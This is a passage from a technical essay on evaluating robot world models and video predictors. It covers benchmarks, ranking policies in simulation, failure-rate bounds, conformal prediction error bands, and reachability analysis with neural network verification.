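The outcome scores are probably too generous. The statements cover all the objects whose state is clear, including those the robot didn't touch. If there are three fruits on the table and the model wrongly shows one of them in the gripper, it can still score two thirds for that attempt. The judge, GPT-5.5, also makes mistakes. It accepted every statement when shown the real images, but the researchers then replaced 40 outcome images with earlier ones from the same runs that contradicted the statements. A perfect judge would have brought the outcome score down to zero. It fell by only 67.9% on average, so GPT-5.5 seems to have accepted about a third of the false statements. The scores are more reliable for comparing models. When 119 people compared pairs of predictions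 with the real recording, their preferences matched the four measures 88 to 93% of the time.

### Plausible videos and filmed outcomes

Many benchmarks for video models have no recorded outcome to compare with, so they score whether a video is plausible. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 350 prompts from areas such as driving, robotics and industry. People scored the videos out of 10, with up to three points for following the instruction, five for obeying physical principles such as gravity and the conservation of mass, and two for general visual quality. The researchers collected 67,000 of these labels and used them to train a small model to score videos automatically. The best video model in early 2025, Kling, scored 8.82.

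This kind of test can detect an object that floats or passes through another one, but not the false grasp in the fruit-picking video, because a gripper picking up a fruit doesn't break any physical law.

Physics-IQ compares generated videos with filmed outcomes. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues staged 66 events, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each event twice from three angles, which gave 396 videos. A model is given either the first three seconds or a single frame, and generates the next five seconds. The score is based on how closely the generated and real videos match in their pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurs. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as well as two takes of the same event match each other. The regions of movement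 in two real takes overlapped by only about 68%.

The best model scored 29.5 in early 2025. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos were the hardest for another AI model to distinguish from real ones. Across the eight models tested, realism had no significant correlation with the physics score. Eight models are too few to rule out a connection, and Sora lost points partly because it kept cutting to new camera angles. Models that start from a single frame are also at a disadvantage, because one frame doesn't show how fast things are moving.

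Scores have risen since then. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia reports that the largest version of its model scored 43.8 when starting from one image and 59.7 when starting from video. Generating several videos and having another program choose the best raised these scores to 48.9 and 63.4.

The benchmark also had problems. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) revised 57.6% of the samples and more than a third of the prompts. When six models were tested on both versions, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings. This corresponds to about 4 of the 15 pairs of models changing places, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), written by the developers of the winning model, compares 17 models on the revised version using results up to 16 September 2026. The highest image-to-video score was 45.5%. The developers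 also found that two other models scored higher when the prompts described the physics of the scene, so the score depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

A predictor that does well on filmed outcomes may not make a robot better at its job. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots, simulated agents and world models. Of these, 113 measure success at a task and 43 measure the quality of predictions or generated videos. Only four convert predictions into actions and score the result, and only 11 directly compare policies with and without a world model. They conclude that existing benchmarks can't settle whether world models make robots better.

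### Ranking policies in a simulated world

Developers also use predictors to compare policies before running them on a robot. The policy receives a starting image and chooses a movement, the world model generates the next images, and the policy uses those to choose again. The share of these rollouts that succeed is the policy's predicted success rate. Researchers compare predicted and real success rates over many runs, rather than comparing each rollout with a single recording, because the policy may choose different movements in the generated world than it would in the real one.

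In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team compared simulated robot runs with real ones. The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to follow the movements of a two-armed robot. It then tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in simulation and on real robots. People judged whether each eight-second generated video showed a success. The team made more than 1,600 real runs, including further tests with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The simulated runs ranked the eight versions accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

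Most such studies report two measures of agreement. Pearson correlation shows how closely the predicted and real rates follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures errors in the ranking. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and there are n policies, then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot V_{ij}$$

where V is 1 if the simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies that really succeed 60% and 62% of the time costs very little, while swapping policies at 40% and 80% costs a lot. *SimFoundry* (2026) gives the reason for using both measures, which is that correlation doesn't directly test whether the ranking is right.

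Neither the correlation nor the MMRV tests whether the predicted success rates are right. Suppose three policies actually succeed in 90%, 80% and 60% of runs, and the world model predicts 50%, 45% and 35%. The correlation is a perfect 1 and the MMRV is a perfect 0, but every prediction is at least 25 points too low.

It is easy to see how this can happen. Let s be a policy's real success rate. Let m be the share of real successes that the world model turns into failures, for example because an object vanishes from the video, and let h be the share of real failures that it turns into successes. The predicted success rate is

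$$s' = (1-m)\,s + h\,(1-s) = h + (1-m-h)\,s$$

If m and h are the same for every policy, this is a straight line, and it slopes upwards as long as m + h is less than 1. The ranking is then correct no matter how wrong the rates are. In the example, m is 45% and h is 5%.

The ranking can be wrong when m or h differs between policies. For example, one policy may tend to miss small objects by a few millimetres, while another knocks them off the table. A world model that shows false grasps will show more of the first policy's failures as successes, so it will overrate that policy.

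*DreamTrue* (2026) shows how false grasps affect success rates in an experiment with four policies on three tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. The best-fitting line for the original world model's predictions was s′ = 0.919s + 0.087. By the formula above, h is about 9% and m is close to zero, so on average the model predicted success for about one in eleven runs that failed and hardly ever predicted failure for runs that succeeded. Further training reduced the average error in the success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points and almost eliminated the overall bias. But the 240 test runs provide only about ten for each combination of policy, task and difficulty, and the "real" outcomes came from a physics simulator.

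Predicted success rates can err in either direction. Veo's were too low, while those from both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) were too high. An engineer needs real runs to measure the direction and size of the error before correcting for it.

### How much a correlation shows

The correlations in these studies are often high, but many come from small samples. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), researchers built a world model meant to capture failures as well as successes. They compared its predictions with real results for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. The correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002, both close to ideal. But the correlation is based on only six pairs of numbers, so its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1, before accounting for any errors by GPT-5, which judged the videos.

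The measured success rates are uncertain too. If a policy succeeds in about half of 80 real runs, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so tests of that size can't reliably rank two policies that differ by 5 points. *Persistent Robot World Models* used only five real runs for each task and policy, so one lucky run could change a success rate by 20 points.

Simulated runs are much cheaper than real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies using 100 hours of computing on Nvidia hardware, and its ranking closely matched a public leaderboard of real robot tests. The correlation improved with more simulated trials, which reduce the effect of chance but don't remove errors that the world model makes every time.

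Combining results from several tasks can also make a predictor look better than it is. If every policy succeeds about 90% of the time at an easy task and 20% at a hard one, a predictor that captures only this difference in difficulty will show a high correlation with the real results, even though it can't rank the policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies in reconstructed scenes, but the figure combines three tasks and several levels of difficulty. *Physical Canvas* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating the correlation separately for each of four tasks, with three policies per task, each tested on three batches of 20 scenes. The average correlation was 0.602 with the team's earlier world model and 0.885 after the team added supervision of the physical state to the model's training.

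World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) claims that the company's simulations predict which policies will do better on real robots and where those policies will fail. The company is reporting its own early results.

How accurate a simulated test must be depends on the decision. A correct ranking is enough to choose which policy to develop further, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* recommends using simulated results mainly for this purpose. Before releasing a policy, the owner also needs to know how often it will fail and how badly. Two policies can both succeed 95% of the time, but one may fail by stopping early and the other by hitting someone's hand. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the "risk profile", along with the ranking and the success rates, among the things a simulated test should preserve.

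The Veo team also used its simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors on it. When the team recreated the scenes with real props, the robot did the same things. This is a valuable use of a world model because nobody gets hurt in a generated scene. But these tests can't show that there are no other dangers, and the team reports that the simulator still has difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

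### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a robot arm has pushed 300 cups and none of them fell. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If each push independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of n pushes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

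The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Thirty clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, and 300 show that it is below 1%. If the arm makes 1,000 pushes a day, a rate just under 1% still means almost ten fallen cups a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The acceptable failure rate for road vehicles is far lower, so by the same formula they would have to be driven an enormous distance without a failure.

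One fall in 300 pushes raises the upper limit on the fall rate to about 1.6%, and getting it below 1% would take about 475 pushes in total, with no further falls. An engineer who fixes the fault can't drop that run from the count, because the repaired robot needs its own test.

The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and come from the same conditions as the robot's future work. Three hundred pushes of one cup across one table in an afternoon don't meet that standard. If the table is unusually level, all 300 pushes benefit from it, so the results are weak evidence about the next table.

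An engineer can simulate as many runs as she likes, but even a million without a failure only put an upper bound on the failure rate inside the simulator. To apply that bound to the real robot, she needs to know how often the simulator predicts success when the real robot fails, which is h in the formula above. She can measure h only with recordings of real failures, and the 3/n rule applies to those as well. If she replays 30 recorded failures and the simulator reproduces all of them, it could still miss up to 10% of similar failures, and every failure of a kind she has never recorded.

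The DeepMind team recommends combining large-scale simulated testing with careful, small-scale tests on real hardware. For the cup-pushing arm, this could mean searching thousands of simulated pushes for the speeds and surfaces where cups come closest to falling, then spending most of the real pushes there. Because the engineer picked hard cases, those runs wouldn't give the failure rate in normal use, and she would need a separate set of ordinary pushes for the 3/n rule. She should also record where each cup stopped, so she can use the distances between the forecast and actual stopping points to calculate an error band.

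## Putting an error band on a forecast

An engineer has recorded 99 pushes and measured how far each cup stopped from its forecast stopping point. On the next push, the cup is forecast to stop 5 cm from the edge of the table. *Conformal prediction* uses the 99 errors to put a band around this forecast that has a stated chance of containing the real stopping point. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the standard version, which has five steps.

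1. Choose a score that is larger when the forecast is worse. Here it is the error in centimetres.
2. Choose α, the acceptable chance that the outcome falls outside the band. For a 90% band, α is 0.1.
3. Calculate the score for n recorded pushes that the predictor did not train on, since errors on training pushes would usually make the band too narrow. These are the calibration pushes.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
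5. Extend the band by that amount on each side of the new forecast.

With 99 pushes and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 cm, the band for the next cup covers 2 to 8 cm from the edge. If that error is 6 cm, the band reaches past the edge, and the engineer should choose a gentler push.

### Why it works

The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the new push and the calibration pushes doesn't change their joint probability. Independent pushes under the same conditions are exchangeable.

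Imagine that the new push has happened, and rank its error together with the 99 old ones from smallest to largest. By exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It falls inside the band exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90/100. For any n, if no two errors are equal,

$$P(\text{new error} \le k\text{-th smallest old error}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

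Ties can only raise this probability. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (2022) shows that without ties it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the band is hardly wider than necessary.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new push counts as one of the ranked cases. With 20 calibration pushes, the correct choice is the 19th smallest error. The 90% point of the list is the 18th, which would give a coverage of 18/21, or 86%. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that the 90% point may be good enough in very large samples, but only under stronger conditions on the data.

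If k is larger than n, none of the recorded errors is large enough to set the band's width, so the band is infinite. A finite 90% band therefore needs at least 9 calibration pushes, and a finite 99% band needs at least 99.

### Choosing the score

The guarantee holds however bad the predictor is. If the engineer calibrates the dry-road braking formula on wet-road stops from 20 m/s, every forecast is about 29 m too short, and the band extends 29 m each way. The band is valid, but its lower half is useless because no car stopped in less than the forecast distance. A better score here is the signed error, the real distance minus the forecast distance. The k-th smallest of these values gives an upper limit on the stopping distance, which is what a driver needs. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

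The score can also make the band wider for harder cases. If the engineer has an *ensemble* of separately trained predictors, she can divide each error by the spread of their forecasts and calibrate that ratio. The band around a new forecast is then wider the more the predictors' forecasts differ.

The spread among an ensemble's forecasts is a poor error band by itself. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a released world model of a four-legged robot that has five predictors sharing part of one network. At 100 steps, the spread ranked forecasts by their error well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the error was smaller than one standard deviation of the spread in only 4.6% of cases, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated bell curve. One cause was that the released code starts every predictor's next step from the ensemble's average forecast, which stops the predictors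 from drifting apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecast, the figure rose to 33%. Rescaling the original spread with recorded errors corrected the one-standard-deviation band but not the two-standard-deviation band.

### A band for every step of a rollout

A robot that has to avoid a moving object needs to know where the object will be at every step. Errors usually grow with time, so the steps of one rollout are not exchangeable. Each calibration case therefore has to be a whole run, and 99 pushes filmed for ten steps each count as 99 cases rather than 990.

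One solution is to compute a separate band for each step. If each of ten bands has a 1% chance of missing, the chance that at least one misses is at most 10%, because the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. But dividing α by ten widens the bands and can require more pushes. With 99 pushes, k becomes 100 × 0.99 = 99, so each band must extend to the largest error recorded at its step. With 20 steps, each band has α = 0.005, and k is 99.5 rounded up to 100. Since there are only 99 errors, the engineer needs at least 199 pushes to get a finite band.

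This method also makes the error band wider than it needs to be, because misses tend to occur together. If a pedestrian turns left unexpectedly, the forecast will be wrong at most of the later steps, but adding up the chances counts each miss as a separate failure.

A better method gives each run a single score, its worst error at any step. The engineer again has 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. The resulting band has at least a 90% chance of containing the entire path, however many steps the path has. But the worst error usually comes late in the run, so the band is much too wide at the start.

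Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, correct this by weighting the steps. If eₜ is the error at step t and wₜ its weight, the score for a run is

$$R = \max(w_1 e_1,\; w_2 e_2,\; \dots,\; w_T e_T)$$

If C is the k-th smallest score, the band at step t extends C/wₜ each way. If a predictor's error grows by about the same amount each step, the weights could be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the band widens steadily. Cleaveland and colleagues numerically optimise the weights on some of the recorded runs and calibrate on the rest. Using the same runs for both would fit the weights to those runs, so their scores would no longer be exchangeable with the new run's. In tests on forecasts of pedestrians' paths and a fighter jet's altitude, their bands were much smaller than those from dividing α among the steps.

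### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 pushes that the engineer might have recorded. Once she has recorded one set, the band is fixed, and its true coverage may be higher or lower. If the pushes are independent and no errors are tied, this coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof. For 99 pushes, the distribution is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 90%, but 46% of sets give coverage below 90%, and about one set in twenty gives coverage below 85%.

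If this is too risky, the engineer can use a larger error from the list. With the 95th smallest of the 99, the true coverage is at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets. Using 999 pushes instead of 99 also helps, because it reduces the standard deviation of the coverage from three percentage points to one.

The 90% is also an average over cases. Suppose four fifths of the pushes are on wood and the rest are on a rubber mat, where forecasts are worse. A band that contains 97% of outcomes on wood and 62% on the mat has an overall coverage of 90%. Anyone who uses the robot only on the mat will see more than a third of outcomes fall outside the band.

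Ideally, the band would have a 90% chance of containing the outcome of each particular push, given everything known beforehand. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, cite a proof that no method can guarantee this from finite data without further assumptions, unless its bands are too wide to be informative.

### Keeping clear of pedestrians

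Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used these bands to plan a robot's path among pedestrians. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, and the band around the person's forecast position at some step has radius C, the planner requires

$$\text{distance from robot to forecast position} \ge 0.5 + C$$

If the person is within C of the forecast, the robot is at least 0.5 m away. The planner treats every position in the band as possible, as in worst-case planning. It plans several steps ahead, but the robot makes only the first movement before observing the pedestrians again and replanning. The bands that matter therefore stay small, because they only have to cover the next step. In a simulation with three pedestrians, the average path score (lower is better) was 367 with replanning and 414 when the robot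 followed its first plan to the end.

The bands in that simulation came from 2,000 calibration runs, with α = 0.05 divided over 20 steps. They contained the pedestrians' complete paths in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%, against a target of 95%. In a second test, a simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and broke the distance rule in one run out of 100. The proof does not strictly apply to this test. The runs had 60 steps, but the researchers divided α by 30 because they had too little data to divide it by 60. They also used the narrowest of several bands and loosened the distance rule so that the planner always had a solution.

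Without such loosening, there may be no plan that satisfies the rule, and then the guarantee no longer applies. A robot in that position has to stop, or ask a person for help if it has a calibrated rule for doing so.

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two planners that build on this work. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) also builds on it, using the bands to make "shields" that restrict the robot's actions as it moves.

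### When people react to the robot

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't change how pedestrians walk, which they consider roughly true for a car that drives cautiously. But if engineers record pedestrians around a slow car and then let the car drive faster, people may step back or wait, and then the recordings are no longer exchangeable with the new situation.

Recording again doesn't fully solve the problem, because new recordings change the band, the new band changes the car's plan, and the new plan changes what the pedestrians do. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car and a predictor that deliberately ignores this reaction. They wanted 90% coverage, but when they calibrated once and kept the band, its coverage of the pedestrian's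 path fell almost to zero. When they recalibrated after each round of driving, coverage was still close to zero in the early rounds, because each band was based on the pedestrian's response to the previous plan.

Their solution is to recalibrate each round and add a margin for the change of plan. Let q be the band that fits the latest recordings, r the band used in the last round and r′ the next one. The researchers assume that changing the band by one metre changes the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres. The next band then has to satisfy

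$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|$$

For example, with r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.25, the smallest safe r′ is 1.04 m. If the next recordings also give q = 0.8 m, the band shrinks to 0.85 m. In the simulation, bands calculated this way kept at least 90% coverage and settled at a radius of about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the band that had failed.

The guarantee requires a known or estimated κ and a starting band that is already safe. The hardest assumption to defend for real people is that a small change in driving has a limited effect, because someone waiting at the kerb may decide to cross when a car slows down very slightly. The pedestrian experiment used 1,000 simulated runs per round, which would be hard to collect on a street.

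A second experiment, with one drone flying among five others, is weaker evidence for the margin. The band shrank from 8 m to about 1 m and kept its coverage, but no drones collided under any of the methods, including those without the margin. The other drones had been trained to avoid collisions, so changing the first drone's plan had little effect on them.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also alternates between recording and recalibrating until the band stops changing. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the existing proof for iterative calibration shows that it converges under certain conditions, but not that the band has the right coverage after each update.

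### Weighting the old errors

A cup doesn't react to the robot's plans, but changing the robot's policy can still make the error band wrong, even with the same cup and predictor. Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration pushes were gentle, with errors under 1 cm, and nine were hard, with errors from 2 to 4 cm. A band set at the 90th smallest error then extends only as far as the largest error from a gentle push. If half the pushes under a new policy are hard, all of those fall outside the band and coverage drops to about 50%.

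An error band can become less reliable when a planner uses the forecasts to choose an action. If the planner compares a hundred possible pushes and picks the one with the best forecast result, it will tend to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic. A band that contains the actual result for 90% of possible pushes may contain it for far fewer of the pushes the planner chooses.

*Weighted* conformal prediction corrects for a known change in how often each kind of case occurs. Each old error's weight is the new frequency of that kind of case divided by the old one. In the example, the share of hard pushes rises from one in eleven to one in two, so hard pushes get a weight of 5.5 and gentle ones 0.55. The new push is weighted the same way, and its unknown error counts as infinite. The engineer adds up the weights from the smallest error upwards until she reaches 90% of the total. If the new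 push is hard, she reaches 90% at the largest of the nine hard errors, so the band is up to 4 cm instead of under 1 cm.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this on a released world model that predicts features of the next camera image. They kept the model fixed and used 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a real Franka robot arm picked, pushed or folded things. The model's error tended to increase with the size of the arm movement (correlation 0.80), so they drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones, and increased this difference in stages. The nominal coverage was 90%.

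| Difference between calibration and test cases | Coverage, unweighted | Coverage, weighted | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Strong | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strongest | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Changing only the weights brought coverage back up from 55% to about 91%. But a few cases then carried most of the weight, so the width of the band depended heavily on them, and the 500 calibration cases were equivalent to only 73 equally weighted ones (last column). Capping the weights at five raised that number to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights no longer matched the test cases.

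In practice nobody knows the exact frequencies. Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones by the size of the movement. Training it requires no new outcomes, so an engineer could do it before the new policy has moved anything, using the situations and actions the policy is expected to produce. Mittal and Gupta also prove that errors in the weights can lower the coverage by at most the total variation distance between the real mix of new cases and the mix the weights imply. That distance is the largest difference in the probability the two mixes give to any event, and here it was below 1%.

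The experiment was an easy test of estimating the weights, because the researchers created the difference themselves and their classifier had the right form and the one feature that mattered. They drew calibration and test cases from the same 192 transitions, and no robot carried out a new policy. The result is strong evidence that a world model's error band can fail when only the choice of actions changes, but weaker evidence that an engineer could estimate the weights as accurately for a real policy.

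Weighting can't help with pushes harder than any on record, because there are no old errors to weight. It also assumes that the same push in the same situation still has the same range of outcomes, which would be false if someone waxed the table. Long rollouts are also a problem because the weights for successive actions multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose the recorded action at each of ten steps, the whole run gets a weight of 1,024.

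### Separate bands for separate conditions

Another approach is to divide the cases into groups, such as pushes on wood and pushes on rubber, and calibrate each group separately. Every group then has its own 90% guarantee, even if a new policy changes how often each group occurs. The guarantee can still fail if the policy changes the mix of cases within a group.

Marques and Berenson's method, OCULAR, forms such groups from camera images. It turns each image into a map that labels each area of the ground ahead by type, then compresses the map to a few numbers. A decision tree sorts the calibration cases into groups with similar errors, using these numbers along with the robot's velocity and intended action. OCULAR then calibrates each group on cases not used to build the tree.

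They tested it on a simulated robot whose motion model was right on normal ground but wrong on slippery ground. The table shows coverage on four maps, against a target of 90%.

| Calibration | Normal ground | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% |
| One band for all conditions | 100% | 62–72% |
| Groups based on position, with data from the same map | 91% | 93–94% |
| Groups based on images, with data from the other three maps | 91% | 91–94% |

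The single band was too small on slippery ground and 40 to 53 times larger than necessary on normal ground. When the robot planned with it, every run failed because all the plans seemed to lead to a collision. With either kind of grouping, all 30 runs on each map succeeded. The method needed the images to tell the two kinds of ground apart. Without them, it used regions about 60 times larger than necessary on normal ground.

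With images, the robot doesn't need recordings from the place where it will work, but it does need recordings of similar ground. It can't learn how ice affects its motion without having driven on it. Grouping also takes a lot of data. OCULAR had between 176,000 and 242,000 recorded steps and used 70% of them to form the groups. Marques and Berenson report that poor settings for the tree or the image compression can reduce coverage below the target. Their proof covers only one step ahead, so the successful plans relied on an unproven extension to several steps. All the tests were in simulation.

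### Adjusting the band during use

*Adaptive* conformal prediction doesn't require exchangeability. It changes the band as outcomes arrive. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, applied it to robots. In the basic version, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the working level αₜ changes after each forecast:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

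Here mₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working level adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.018, which widens the next band, and each success raises it by 0.002. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level stays steady when one outcome in ten misses.

The proof that this works is short. Adding up the changes over N forecasts gives

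$$\alpha_{N+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma\,(N\alpha - \text{number of misses})$$

The left side stays bounded because the band is infinite and can't miss when the working level is zero or below, and is empty and always misses when the level is one or above. Dividing by γN shows that the share of misses approaches α as N grows, whatever the pedestrians or cups do.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average. After a sudden change, the band may miss many outcomes in a row, then restore the average later by being too wide. Cleaveland and colleagues consider such guarantees insufficient for self-driving cars. The method widens its band only after an outcome has fallen outside it, and for a car that outcome could be a collision.

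## Proving that a forecast stays within limits

Unlike an error band, which allows for some misses, a proof has to cover every case in a stated range. Suppose a cup leaves the gripper at 0.45 to 0.55 m/s on a table where the friction coefficient μ is between 0.25 and 0.35, and the edge is 8 cm away. The sliding distance v²/(2μg) is longest for the fastest cup on the slipperiest table, 6.2 cm, and shortest for the opposite combination, 2.9 cm, so no push in these ranges sends the cup over the edge. These two calculations bound every case because the distance always rises with speed and falls with friction. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers bound the outcomes step by step with *reachability analysis*.

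### Moving a whole set forward

The *reachable set* contains every state a system could be in at a later time, given the stated uncertainties. Reachability analysis follows this whole set rather than the single state that an ordinary rollout follows.

1. Write down the set of possible starting states, such as a range of positions and a range of speeds.
2. Write down the allowed disturbances. For the cup, this could be any friction value in the range, changing from place to place.
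3. Compute a set that contains every state the dynamics can produce in one step, from any state in the current set and under any allowed disturbance.
4. Repeat until the end of the forecast.
5. Check that none of the sets overlaps the forbidden region, here every position beyond the edge.

If f is the dynamics and W the set of disturbances, step 3 requires

$$X_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x,w) : x \in X_k,\; w \in W \,\}$$

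With time steps of 0.02 s, the cup's first set has positions from 0.9 to 1.1 cm and speeds from 0.38 to 0.50 m/s. After twelve steps every cup has stopped, between 3.4 and 6.7 cm. But the exact formula allows a cup to stop at 2.9 cm, which is outside this range. The stepping rule overshoots because it moves the cup for the whole step at the speed it had when the step began. Here the error is on the safe side, but a proof can't depend on that. Rigorous programs add a margin for the stepping rule's error and also cover the moments between steps, when a fast object could cross a thin obstacle.

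Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, as *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (2018) notes, so programs compute a larger set that contains the true one and has a simple shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid. If the larger set stays clear of the forbidden region, the true set does too. If it overlaps the region, the check is inconclusive, because the push may be dangerous or the larger set may just be too large. Simulating 100,000 random starting states produces only possible outcomes, but it may miss the worst one.

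### Why the set swells

Each step adds a little empty space to the computed set, and the next step treats that space as possible states. This is the *wrapping effect*. For example, when a lamp makes small swings without friction, its state goes round a circle once per swing on a graph of its angle against its suitably scaled speed. A square of possible states turns with it. If the program draws a new upright square around the tilted one every eighth of a swing, each new square is √2 times as wide as the last. After one full swing, the real set is the same size as at the start, but the computed set is 16 times as wide.

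One remedy is to split the starting set into small parts, follow each separately and combine the results, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes. Another is to use shapes that record how the quantities vary together. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses both methods, and represents each set by a linear formula plus an interval that bounds the formula's error. In one test, splitting the starting set into eight parts cut the volume of the reachable set by 70% and increased the computing time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

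### How fast a small error can grow

Reachable sets show what follows from uncertainty about the start and the disturbances. The predictor may also be slightly wrong at every step. Suppose its one-step error is at most ε, and one predicted step makes the distance between two states at most L times as large. If eₖ is the error after k steps, then

$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon$$

because each step stretches the old error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. Starting from an exactly known state, the error after T steps is

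$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

At L = 1 the fraction is undefined, but the sum is simply Tε. For ε = 1 cm, the limits are:

| Sensitivity L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 cm | 8.8 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.1 | 6.1 cm | 57 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 187 cm |

If L is less than 1, old errors shrink with each step, and at L = 0.9 the total error cannot exceed 10 cm. If L is greater than 1, the error bound soon becomes too large to be useful for a long forecast, which is a good reason to observe the scene again and replan every few steps.

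These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way. L also has to hold for the most sensitive state in the region, even if the robot rarely goes there. A millimetre can decide whether a rope catches on the edge of a slot, so L is very large in that case. *From Global to Local* (2026) avoids some of this pessimism by using sampled pairs of states to estimate how far trajectories drift apart, but this makes its guarantee only probabilistic.

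L is a property of the predictor, so a program can bound it. But ε measures how far the predictor is from the real world, so it can't be computed from the predictor alone. The largest error on a set of test pushes doesn't bound ε, since a larger error may occur between the tested cases.

### Bounding a neural network

The cup's formula was easy to bound because the distance either only rises or only falls as each input increases, but a neural network's output has no such pattern. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verification program bounds it. The program breaks the network into elementary operations and encloses each one between two straight lines.

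Take the tiny network x − ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and let x be anywhere from −1 to 1. The true output is between −1 and 0. If a program bounds the two terms separately, it gets −1 to 1 for x and 0 to 1 for ReLU(x), so its range for the difference is −2 to 1. That is three times too wide, because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same x. With straight lines, the program can use

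$$x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}$$

Subtracting from x gives a lower limit of (x − 1)/2, which is never below −1, and an upper limit of 0. In this case the bounds are exact.

In a larger network the lines leave gaps, and the bound may be too loose to show whether the forecast stays within its limits. The verifier then divides the range of inputs and computes a new bound for each part. Splitting the example at zero removes the gap, because ReLU is a straight line on each side. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of parts at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" is common when the network is large or time runs out.

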